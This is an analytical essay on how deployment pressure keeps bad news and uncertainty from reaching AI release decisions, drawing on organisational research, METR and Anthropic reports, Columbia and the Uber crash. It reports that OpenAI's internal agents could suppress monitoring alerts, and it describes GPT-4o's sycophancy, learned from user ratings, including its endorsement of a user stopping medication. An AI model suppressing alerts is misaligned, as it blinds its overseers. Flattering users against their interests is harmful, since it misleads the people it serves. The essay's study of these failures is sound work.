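Having less time left to fix a defect makes people slightly more likely to report it, although accounts of deployment pressure usually assume the opposite. This is probably because they can't put off reporting a defect that will reach a customer next month, as they could if they had a year to fix it. Park and colleagues suggest that managers could encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to fix defects.

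Blame mattered about twice as much as urgency. Students were more willing to report a supplier's fault than their own, with a total effect of about 0.26 by the same calculation. This is discouraging for AI teams, where the person who finds a problem often helped build the model.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the urgency result. The model has no direct link from urgency to willingness, so it cannot isolate any effect from fear of delaying the project. Any such fear did not outweigh the other effects, because the simple correlation between urgency and willingness was also positive, though weak. The calculation also used how urgent the situation felt to each student rather than the deadline they were assigned, so random assignment does not rule out the possibility that conscientious people both feel more urgency and are readier to report. The two deadlines also did not feel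 very different, as even students with a year to go rated the urgency at about 5.1 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for those with a month.

The students also had nothing to lose. In a second experiment in Park's dissertation, participants imagined finding a software bug that could ruin a financial company's clients. They read that the boss disliked hearing about anything that might delay a project, that the company had fired people for reporting such news, and that nobody would ever know if they kept quiet. Their average willingness to report immediately was still about 5.5 out of 7. People who really expected to lose their jobs would probably be less willing to report.

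The experiment is best read as a test of time pressure alone, because no participant had a bonus that depended on the delivery date or a rival about to launch first. It suggests that a close deadline does not by itself stop people from reporting bad news, and that the stronger deterrents may be blame and what the boss will do with the news.

Related experiments point to other influences. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied the harm that a project's failure would cause. Its model, which also included how much wrongdoing people saw, accounted for 24% of the variation in willingness to report. A later model by Keil and other colleagues, which included the organisation's climate and information asymmetry (the employee knows things the boss does not), accounted for 38%. Park's model accounted for 32%. All three leave most of the variation unexplained,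 so no single pressure or fear is likely to fully explain why people don't report.

### Accidents that workers leave unreported

Studies of workplace accidents involve people whose jobs are at stake. In *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, Tahira Probst and Maja Graso surveyed 212 copper miners in the southwestern United States and linked production pressure to unreported accidents. Miners who felt more pressure also had more negative attitudes to reporting in general. Those with positive attitudes had fewer injuries but were more likely to report the ones they had.

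This suggests that pressure makes people think worse of reporting, and that they then report less. But a supervisor who discouraged reports could cause both the worse attitude and the impression of pressure.

Pressure discouraged miners from reporting but seemed to encourage the students, possibly because the two kinds of news affect the deadline differently. A software team that hears about a defect early has a better chance of delivering on time, while an accident report takes time and adds nothing to the day's output. If this explanation is right, pressure makes people more likely to report news that would rescue the schedule and less likely to report news that would only slow it down. An AI engineer might quickly report a bug that crashes the product but hesitate to report an odd test result that would mainly lead to another month of testing. No study here has tested this explanation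 directly.

Underreporting is common well beyond mining. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 20% figure comes from asking carpentry apprentices whether they had told management about any injury in their careers. The 91% figure is the share of nursing home staff with back pain who had not filed a compensation claim, which takes much more effort than telling a supervisor.

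Twelve of the studies recorded why workers did not report injuries. Eleven of these cited fear, and eleven cited the time and effort of reporting. A company that removed every threat of punishment could therefore still lose reports because people were too busy to write them. Many workers also thought their injuries were too minor to report or just part of the job, much as NASA came to regard O-ring damage.

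The review's findings on workload are inconsistent. Staff at veterans' hospitals who worked more than 80 hours in two weeks were less likely to report, but surgical residents who repeatedly worked more than 80 hours in a single week were more likely to report needlestick injuries. Long hours are only a rough proxy for production pressure, and the residents may have had more reason to worry about infection. Still, these findings make it hard to claim that overwork always keeps people from reporting.

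Many injuries can go unreported even where the safety climate is good. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites earlier research by Probst and colleagues that compared organisations. Workers left 81% of eligible injuries unreported where the safety climate was poor and 47% where it was good. The studies that Kyung and colleagues reviewed had mixed findings on climate. The carpentry apprentices reported less where employers disciplined injured workers, while the hospital staff reported less where they thought management made workers' safety a priority.

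### Why more reported errors can be a good sign

Amy Edmondson, a researcher on teams, expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she instead found that detected error rates across eight units were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly.

The pattern remained after she accounted for how sick each unit's patients were. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the ratings, then interviewed nurses and watched them at work. He found large differences in how openly the units discussed mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from one of the stricter units saying that a manager had made her feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes, and staff trusted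 colleagues not to make them feel worse.

Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Her evidence came from only eight units, and she reached this explanation only after the result had surprised her. But the second researcher's observations make her explanation more convincing, because he had no surprising result to explain.

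Her conclusion creates a problem for anyone who uses incident reports to measure safety. Suppose a team makes 10 errors a month and reports 60% of them, so its manager sees six. A tight deadline then doubles the errors to 20 and halves the share reported to 30%. The manager still sees six and can't tell from the reports that anything has changed.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between AI companies. A developer that publishes many incidents may have more failures than its rivals, or it may look harder for them and admit more of what it finds. An outsider needs a count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report failures to tell which is true. Automatic monitoring can provide that count for some kinds of failure, if the team has built it.

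Edmondson's work made psychological safety a popular idea in management, but later research does not seem to have settled how it affects errors. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) searched for healthcare studies with observable outcomes and excluded those that only asked staff how safe they thought their patients were. They found nine studies with 17,926 participants, most of them nurses in the United States. Five found a significant relationship between psychological safety and the outcomes, but the results did not all point in the same direction.

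In a study of 318 hospital employees in 47 work groups, those who felt psychologically safer reported fewer medical errors. This appears to contradict Edmondson's result. Open discussion may have helped the groups prevent errors, but a group can also have a low count because its members keep quiet about them. The number of reports isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In another study, 78 people in a radiation oncology department considered five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, some much closer to disaster than others. Psychological safety predicted willingness to report, but less strongly the further the event was from causing harm. This is worrying because the mildest near misses are often the earliest warnings. The department's physicians also felt safer than other staff yet used the reporting system less. Evidently, people can feel able to report without thinking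 that reporting is worth the trouble or part of their job.

Montgomery and colleagues could draw no clear conclusion about whether psychological safety makes patients safer, and they rated eight of the nine studies as only fair in quality. The theory is also hard to test. It can predict more reports, because people admit their errors, or fewer, because they learn to avoid them. Unless researchers count errors independently, almost any result can seem to support the theory.

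### Time pressure where people can admit mistakes

An open climate might change how pressure affects people. In *Mitigating work conditions that can inhibit learning from errors*, van Mourik, Grohnert and Gold (2023) asked auditors at two firms in the Netherlands to describe an error they had made and rate how much they had learned from it. Auditors check companies' accounts under strict filing deadlines, which is somewhat like testing a model before its release. The researchers measured time pressure by how much extra time each auditor would have liked for dealing with the error.

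The researchers expected auditors to learn less under time pressure but found no direct relationship between the two. Among auditors who saw their firm as open, meaning that it tolerated mistakes as long as people learned from them, more time pressure was associated with more learning. Each step up the pressure scale was associated with an extra 0.38 points of learning, on a five-point scale, where auditors saw their firm as very open, and 0.23 points where they saw its openness as average.

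The evidence for this pattern is thin. Climate appeared to change the effect of pressure, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study used answers from 141 auditors, but only 97 answered the question about time, and 69 of those wanted no more than 20% extra time. It therefore provides little evidence about people under severe pressure. A further analysis suggested that learning rose with pressure up to a point and then fell.

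The sample may also have favoured auditors who were comfortable talking about their errors. The researchers approached 247 auditors, and 91 gave up after reading instructions that asked for a mistake they had made.

Even if the pattern is real, an auditor can learn from a mistake without telling anyone at the firm about it. The study gives reason not to assume that every deadline damages judgement, but it does not show that open teams under pressure pass on more bad news.

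### Warnings that managers do not hear

Researchers who study software projects also examine the opposite of the mum effect, the "deaf effect", in which a decision-maker ignores bad news. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* tested it in a laboratory experiment. People were more likely to ignore a warning if reporting problems was not part of the messenger's role, or if the messenger did not seem credible.

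This could put some AI engineers at a disadvantage. A developer who notices something strange while working on another part of the product has no formal role as a safety reviewer and may have only an impression to report. An official reviewer would have a better chance of being heard. But Park cites earlier work in which Keil and Daniel Robey found that even information systems auditors, whose job includes giving warnings, are often reluctant to report bad news about projects.

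Employees can also fall silent when decision-makers ignore warnings. Keil and his three co-authors found several cases in which employees took their concerns to people with the power to change or stop a project, and nothing happened. Iacovou told Carrier Management that executives who dismiss warnings risk making employees even more reluctant to speak. An employee who has seen a colleague's warning ignored may decide that another would be a waste of time, even without fearing punishment.

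It is hard to tell afterwards whether staff failed to speak up or managers failed to listen. A manager may honestly say that nobody raised a concern, while the staff just as honestly say that there was no point in raising one. Legal protection for whistleblowers can reduce the risk of retaliation but cannot make a manager listen.

### What AI practitioners describe

None of the experiments above involved AI teams. They tested the effects of urgency, blame, expected harm and the messenger's position, mostly by asking people to imagine a situation. The evidence linking production pressure to unreported accidents comes from workers' self-reports. Some studies of psychological safety measured outcomes independently, but this research mostly compares groups that already differed. Evidence from inside AI development is largely interviews and testimony.

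Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations for a study described in The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). The engineers could readily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems nobody could explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

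The engineers described box-ticking procedures, commercial and deadline pressure, and rewards for speed over rigour. Vlasceanu calls the combined result "compliance theatre", in which an organisation signals an ethical commitment but does not consistently act on it. This resembles the symbolic compliance that Kroll and colleagues describe, as seen by the people who fill in the forms. Vlasceanu also said that her interviewees worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

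Fear of career damage and lack of authority are separate problems. If raising a concern damages an engineer's career, the mum effect is a reasonable response, and a safer way to report could help. An engineer without the authority to add a safeguard may already have reported the problem, perhaps several times, and better reporting would do little for that person. In either case, Vlasceanu's conclusion that more ethics training for individuals will not solve the problem seems sound, provided the engineers really are as aware as they say.

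That is hard to check from interviews. Most people would rather say they saw a problem but lacked the power to fix it than say they missed it. Their managers might remember events differently. The Manchester researchers plan a larger survey, which should better show how common these experiences are, but it will also rely on engineers' own accounts.

Engineers who know about a problem may also not feel that reporting it is their own duty. *Excuses, Excuses*, a paper on the professional identity of AI developers, discusses "the problem of many hands," the difficulty of saying who should answer for a result when many people contributed to it. The paper draws on existing studies in which developers did feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but had no strong professional community that could examine their choices. Park's experiment with the financial bug found a mild version of the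 same gap. Participants agreed more strongly that somebody should tell the boss (6.1 out of 7) than that doing so was their own duty (5.5), even though they were imagining that only they knew about the bug. On a large AI team, dozens of people may have seen the same worrying result, and each can assume that someone else has reported it.

Some uncertainty goes unreported because no one ever considers whether to raise it. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning, including engineers, data scientists and managers. They asked participants how they recognised and dealt with assumptions, and had them comment aloud on passages from the documentation of three large language models.

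The participants did not share a clear idea of what counted as an assumption. They tended to deal with assumptions in response to events, and recorded them vaguely. In the invented example that opens the paper, a product manager is writing up the limitations of a model that predicts how well a tuberculosis drug will work. She realises that her team considered only one source of data because everyone already knew it. Until then the team had not recognised this as a choice, so nobody was hiding it, and even a team with no fear of speaking up would have had nothing to report.

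A deadline might make this worse by leaving less time for reflection, but the study did not test that. The researchers picked the 22 participants from 52 volunteers, favouring people with substantial experience or close involvement in responsible AI work. If these people found assumptions confusing, less experienced colleagues probably would too.

In the most recent testimony from the leading AI companies, an Axios report of November 24, 2026, Mills described growing alarm at OpenAI and Anthropic. Her sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees at several companies felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

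The companies disputed that they were putting speed first. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned delays to the training of a recent model. These replies usefully describe what the companies have done or may do, but not whether an employee with bad news can expect a fair hearing.

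The sources were unnamed, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Even if the report is accurate, it is weak evidence of a mum effect, because it describes active debate about whether to release or even train new models. Anthropic's head of alignment had also warned publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. People at these companies can clearly say that AI in general is dangerous.

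It may be much harder to say that next week's model is not ready than to warn about the whole industry. A senior researcher can give the broader warning without delaying a launch or criticising a colleague's work. An engineer who reports a bad test result a few days before a release does both, and may have to defend an uncertain finding to people who have already announced the date. Mills's sources reveal little about those conversations.

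## How uncertainty drops out between testing and the release decision

A doubt about a model can disappear before it reaches the people who decide on a release, even if everyone reporting the results is honest. A test may produce thousands of results. An evaluator condenses them into a page or two, a manager reduces the pages to a line on a slide, and the person who approves the launch may see only that line. The evaluator and the manager both have to leave something out, and uncertainty is easy to drop because a result still seems complete without it.

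### Four things a team may not know

Sampling error is the gap between a model's score on a test and the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions. Evaluators can calculate it and report it as a range around the score, but the range is easy to delete. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each one, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Readers of the chart had to hover over a dot to see the range.

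A team may also be unsure whether a test measures the right thing. A model that writes short programs well may be poor at maintaining large ones, and testing it on more short programs would measure the first skill more precisely without resolving that doubt. Summaries often leave the doubt out and give only the name of the test. If a set of questions about malicious requests is called a "safety evaluation", a manager who hears that the model passed may assume that it covered other dangers too.

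A test can also fail to bring out a model's abilities. The testers may have had too little time or poor tools, or their tasks may have been too easy to show the model's limits. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities from these tasks. It had a similar problem with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so its measurements in that range were unstable.

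Such a result shows that the model can do at least this much, but it is easy to drop "at least" when reporting it. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" research on leading projects lasting several weeks. Dropping "likely", "fully" and "reliably" would make that a much stronger claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, records this kind of doubt. It argues from page 27 that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then lists as a limitation on page 67 that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. A busy director who starts with the executive summary on page 9 is unlikely to see the caveat on page 67 unless someone passes it on.

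Doubts that testers can't quantify are probably the easiest to lose. Someone who has spent days with a model may sense that it has become worse without being able to say how often or how badly. The person writing the summary can include that impression, which looks weak beside a percentage, or leave it out.

### What "no failures" can hide

The following example is invented. A team wants to know how often a new AI assistant gives dangerous advice. It tries 3,000 prompts that are representative of real use and finds no failures. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely can get through 3,000 prompts by luck. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting it to 5% gives what statisticians call the 95% upper bound:

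(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.1%

When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of prompts. If the true rate were any higher than that bound, the test would find no failures less than one time in 20.

Now suppose that experts have to grade every answer by hand and the launch is on Friday, so the team cuts the test to 300 prompts and again finds no failures. The upper bound rises tenfold to about 1%, but the team still reports "no failures". If people use the assistant ten million times a day, the bound is 10,000 failures a day after the longer test and 100,000 after the shorter one. These bounds show how many daily failures the team has not ruled out. They are not forecasts, and the true number may be zero.

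The shorter test is also more likely to produce no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of producing none, while a test of 300 has a 74% chance. A manager who compares only the number of failures could easily conclude that the team with less time to test had built the safer model.

These bounds assume that the graders notice every failure. If they miss half, both bounds roughly double. The bounds can also hide a danger concentrated in a small group. If 1% of conversations are with people in a crisis, the longer test includes about 30 such conversations, and the upper bound for that group is nearly 10%. The shorter test includes about three, and the bound is 63%, so that test provides almost no information about the people most at risk.

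Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the failure. For a clumsy greeting it probably is, and a team could reasonably stop at 300 prompts. But whoever approves the launch can judge this only if the summary gives the size of the test. Adding "in 300 prompts" after "no failures" would be enough.

### How the doubts about GPT-4o were outweighed

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a test measures the wrong thing and the only warning is not quantified. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said they should not be sycophantic. But no deployment test checked whether the new version met that standard.

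The people who tested the model by hand weren't told to look for sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In hindsight, the best warning OpenAI had was the remark that the model felt slightly off.

The favourable user trial was not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just begun to reward the same kind of ratings in training. The model had learned to please users, and the trial partly measured whether it did. A larger trial would have reduced the sampling error but probably given the same misleading result.

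OpenAI describes its decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the testers' concerns had to outweigh all the favourable numbers, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger would fail.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected accounts of how the model behaved before the rollback. ChatGPT reportedly endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, and another user said it insisted they were a divine messenger after an hour of conversation. These accounts cannot show how common the failures were, but OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare failure could have affected many of them.

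### Deployment pressure or a preference for numbers

Georgetown Law argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, after a year of cuts to safety work. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved a team working on the safety of future, more powerful systems. It then launched Deep Research in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, both before publishing their safety reports. This sequence suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry, but it doesn't show that hurry affected the decision to release this update.

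There are also reasons to doubt that a deadline was responsible. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it had no public launch date to meet. Running the same trial for another week would mostly have produced more approving ratings. OpenAI says it released the update because it trusted the measurements over the testers, which would have been a mistake even with more time.

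The two explanations can overlap, though. A team can turn a tester's suspicion into a measurement by writing, say, 100 prompts in which a user is mistaken or about to do something dangerous, and counting how often the model agrees. This might take a few days, which a team under pressure may not have. Decision-makers who prefer numbers will then side against the tester because nobody had time to measure the problem.

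The public evidence clearly shows that OpenAI favoured numbers over judgement when it released the update, but deployment pressure remains only a possible factor. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the launch, what results the update needed to pass, and what internal reports of sycophancy OpenAI already had. The answers would help settle whether deployment pressure played a part. OpenAI has since promised that doubts can block a launch even without precise measurements.

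### Shorter testing at OpenAI and elsewhere

Press reports are more direct evidence of pressure on testing time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. The newspaper's sources said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

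In April 2025, about two weeks before the sycophantic update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine new models. They had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, and one tester said that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

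OpenAI's reply reasonably addresses some kinds of uncertainty. Computers can run and grade thousands of prompts overnight, so a shorter schedule doesn't have to mean a smaller sample. Automation helps less with deciding what to test, and it may not find abilities that emerge only after people have worked with a model for weeks. If the GPT-4 tester was right, a few days of testing would have missed some of what testers found over the longer period, however many prompts were run.

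The testing times available for 2026 come from a different company, Anthropic. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release that September, which was enough for a small number of tests. METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final wording.

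Ten business days is longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report, but the comparison means little because the ten days cover one outside evaluator's preliminary look at one model. The developer's own staff may have tested that model for much longer. Without regular figures from the companies, outsiders can't tell whether testing times across the industry have recovered or shrunk further.

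### How doubts weakened on the way up at NASA

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how a doubt can become weaker as it is reported up an organisation. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, so the engineers had to estimate the damage partly with a computer model called Crater, which relied on tests with much smaller debris.

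In the title of one slide, they described the test data as indicating "conservatism", meaning that the model tended to overestimate damage. At the bottom, they noted that the piece of foam was about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The foam was about 640 times the volume of anything tested, so the reassurance in the title had little basis. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board included a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, and remarked that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life.

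By the time the mission's managers heard a spoken summary, the conclusion was that the foam posed no danger to the flight. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

The doubt about whether the tests applied at all carried little weight because it appeared as a detail beneath a favourable conclusion, although nobody had concealed the size of the foam. The engineers contributed to this, since their own analysis had concluded that the shuttle could return safely. An AI team could make the same mistake by putting "performs well on safety tests" in a heading and mentioning below it that the tests contained only short conversations.

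Columbia was already in orbit when managers assessed the danger from the foam, so they were not deciding whether to launch. But NASA was trying to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the board judged that this schedule had influenced the managers. If they had treated the foam as a serious danger, they would have had to deal with it before the next flight.

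### Why a confident answer is attractive

People may leave out uncertainty because it makes them look less competent. In *Better Sure Than Safe?* (2004), Magne Jørgensen, Karl Halvor Teigen and Kjetil Moløkken found that when software professionals estimated the least and most work a project would need, their ranges were much too narrow for the confidence they expressed. In one of the paper's four studies, which examined whether feedback rewards this overconfidence, managers tended to think better of people who gave narrow ranges.

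Managers have a legitimate reason to like narrow ranges, since a range of 100 to 10,000 hours is probably correct but useless for planning. But a narrow range looks equally useful whether or not it is accurate, and the manager may not find out if it was until the project ends. Feedback can be even worse in AI safety. An engineer who wrongly plays down a rare failure may never be corrected, while one who reports a wide range has to defend it at the next meeting. Applying the study to AI safety is an argument by analogy, since it concerned hours of work rather than the behaviour of AI models.

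Engineers may also lack a shared vocabulary for uncertainty. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people who worked with machine learning which of six terms were hard to understand and communicate. "Model uncertainty" was among the three hardest, along with "out-of-distribution data" (inputs unlike those a model was trained on) and "online prediction". When participants chose their five main challenges with models in use, 12 included model uncertainty. In a separate question about building models into software, 15 chose unrealistic expectations of what models can do.

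The survey was small, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks and social media. The question asked about understanding and communicating the term together, so the answers don't distinguish engineers who are confused themselves from those who struggle to explain the idea to others. "Model uncertainty" also often refers to the uncertainty in a single prediction. A team's doubt about whether its model is safe is different, and may be harder to put into words because it has no standard measure.

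### A missing answer counted as a no

Outsiders can see some of this loss of uncertainty in companies' published risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

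Part of that evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about using the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic's summary of the results counted one missing response to a question as a negative response. With so few participants, a single answer is about 6% of the total. More importantly, the summary presented an unknown opinion as a negative one.

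METR also criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers. Its earlier research had found that people answering such surveys have trouble matching their confidence to how often they are right. It also thought the overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it, which could also be dangerous. The survey asked about full automation, so even perfect answers would not have settled that question.

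METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, further evaluations had indicated that the model could not do such research in important fields, and there were no public reports that it had automated any of them. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A correct decision is therefore weak evidence that the process behind it was sound. In response, Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR took these into account in its updated review.

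### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The uncertain estimate in Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was harder to summarise. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a threshold in the company's safety policy applies once Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. An estimate just above a twofold speedup therefore has different consequences from one just below it, even if the evidence doesn't show which is correct.

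The public version of the report described AI's effect on the speed of research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

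METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so they disagreed about how to describe the evidence rather than whether the models were safe.

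Anthropic's wording is partly defensible, because the company's best guess was below two and it thought that guess was more likely to be too high. But the public sentence left out how wide the uncertainty was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later put the acceleration at about two, but Brinsa notes that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate could fall anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. When the range is this wide, reporting only that the best guess is below two gives a false impression of precision.

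The result also depended on which models the analysts included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump in ability and no lasting change of pace. Once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, the data no longer fitted that explanation. Before Challenger's launch, managers made a comparable error by looking only at the flights with damaged O-rings, though outsiders had no way to see Anthropic's missing data.

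Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Readers still cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Competition limited what the public could learn about the uncertainty, whether Anthropic was protecting its lead, trying not to speed up its rivals, or both. But there is no evidence that a planned release influenced the wording in August.

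Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, citing an Associated Press report, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that they covered commercially sensitive details that could help other labs go faster. The uncertainty he expressed was closer to the private version of the August report than to the sentence Anthropic had published.

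## When human intervention points are removed or go unused

A warning that reaches the right person is useful only if that person can still act on it, and human intervention points provide that chance. Deployment pressure can lead a company to remove these points openly, for example by cutting the job of someone who watches a system. It can also leave them in place but make them so slow or burdensome that people stop using them.

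### Four kinds of intervention point

A person can watch a system while it runs, approve an action before it happens, stop a process after it starts, or roll a system back to an earlier state. All four take time, and any of them can be documented without working in practice.

Monitoring doesn't slow a system down, but it takes someone's time for as long as the system runs. A company with twice as many systems therefore needs twice as many people, or has to give each system half as much attention. People are also bad at monitoring. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews research on "automation complacency", the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that usually works. The less often the machine fails, the more likely they are to miss a failure.

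Improving a machine can therefore make its supervisor less useful. In a hypothetical example, a system fails once every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable. The supervisor, who now sees a failure only once every 1,000 hours, gets bored and catches only half of them, so one gets through every 2,000 hours. The tenfold improvement in reliability has only halved the rate of uncaught failures.

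Supervisors also depend on what the system shows them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Requiring human approval delays every action, including harmless ones. If an AI agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes a minute to judge, someone spends more than three hours a day on them, and the agent sits idle whenever that person is busy. The quickest way to save time is to approve requests without reading them. The records then show that someone approved every action, although nobody reviewed it. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a mode that reduces the number of requests. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI explains that a second model checks actions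 that need elevated permissions, then either blocks a risky one or asks the user to confirm it. This saves time, but the user judges only the actions that the second model selects.

Having the authority to halt a process causes almost no loss until someone uses it, and then the losses come all at once. After one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Uber kept the cars off public roads for nine months. Anyone deciding whether to stop must weigh a certain loss against a harm that may never happen, and if stopping does prevent the harm, there may be no evidence that it did. Permission to stop may not be enough on its own, as workers at the NUMMI car plant found.

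Shutting a system down can also take longer than people expect. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident on July 19, 2026. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

To be able to roll back, a team has to keep the earlier version and keep it compatible with everything that has changed since. Even then, restoring the previous GPT-4o took OpenAI about 24 hours, and it could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice. A team that knows it can roll back may also be more willing to skip earlier checks. Skipping them is reasonable when the worst outcome is a badly designed menu, but not when the harm is done before anyone notices it.

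Which human intervention points can help depends on how quickly the harm happens. For example, a meeting would be too slow when a car is two seconds away from a pedestrian.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for nearly a third of the trip, and looked up only about a second before the impact.

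The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It also examined why safety had come to depend so heavily on one person's attention.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and ignored her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings, so it knew they happened.

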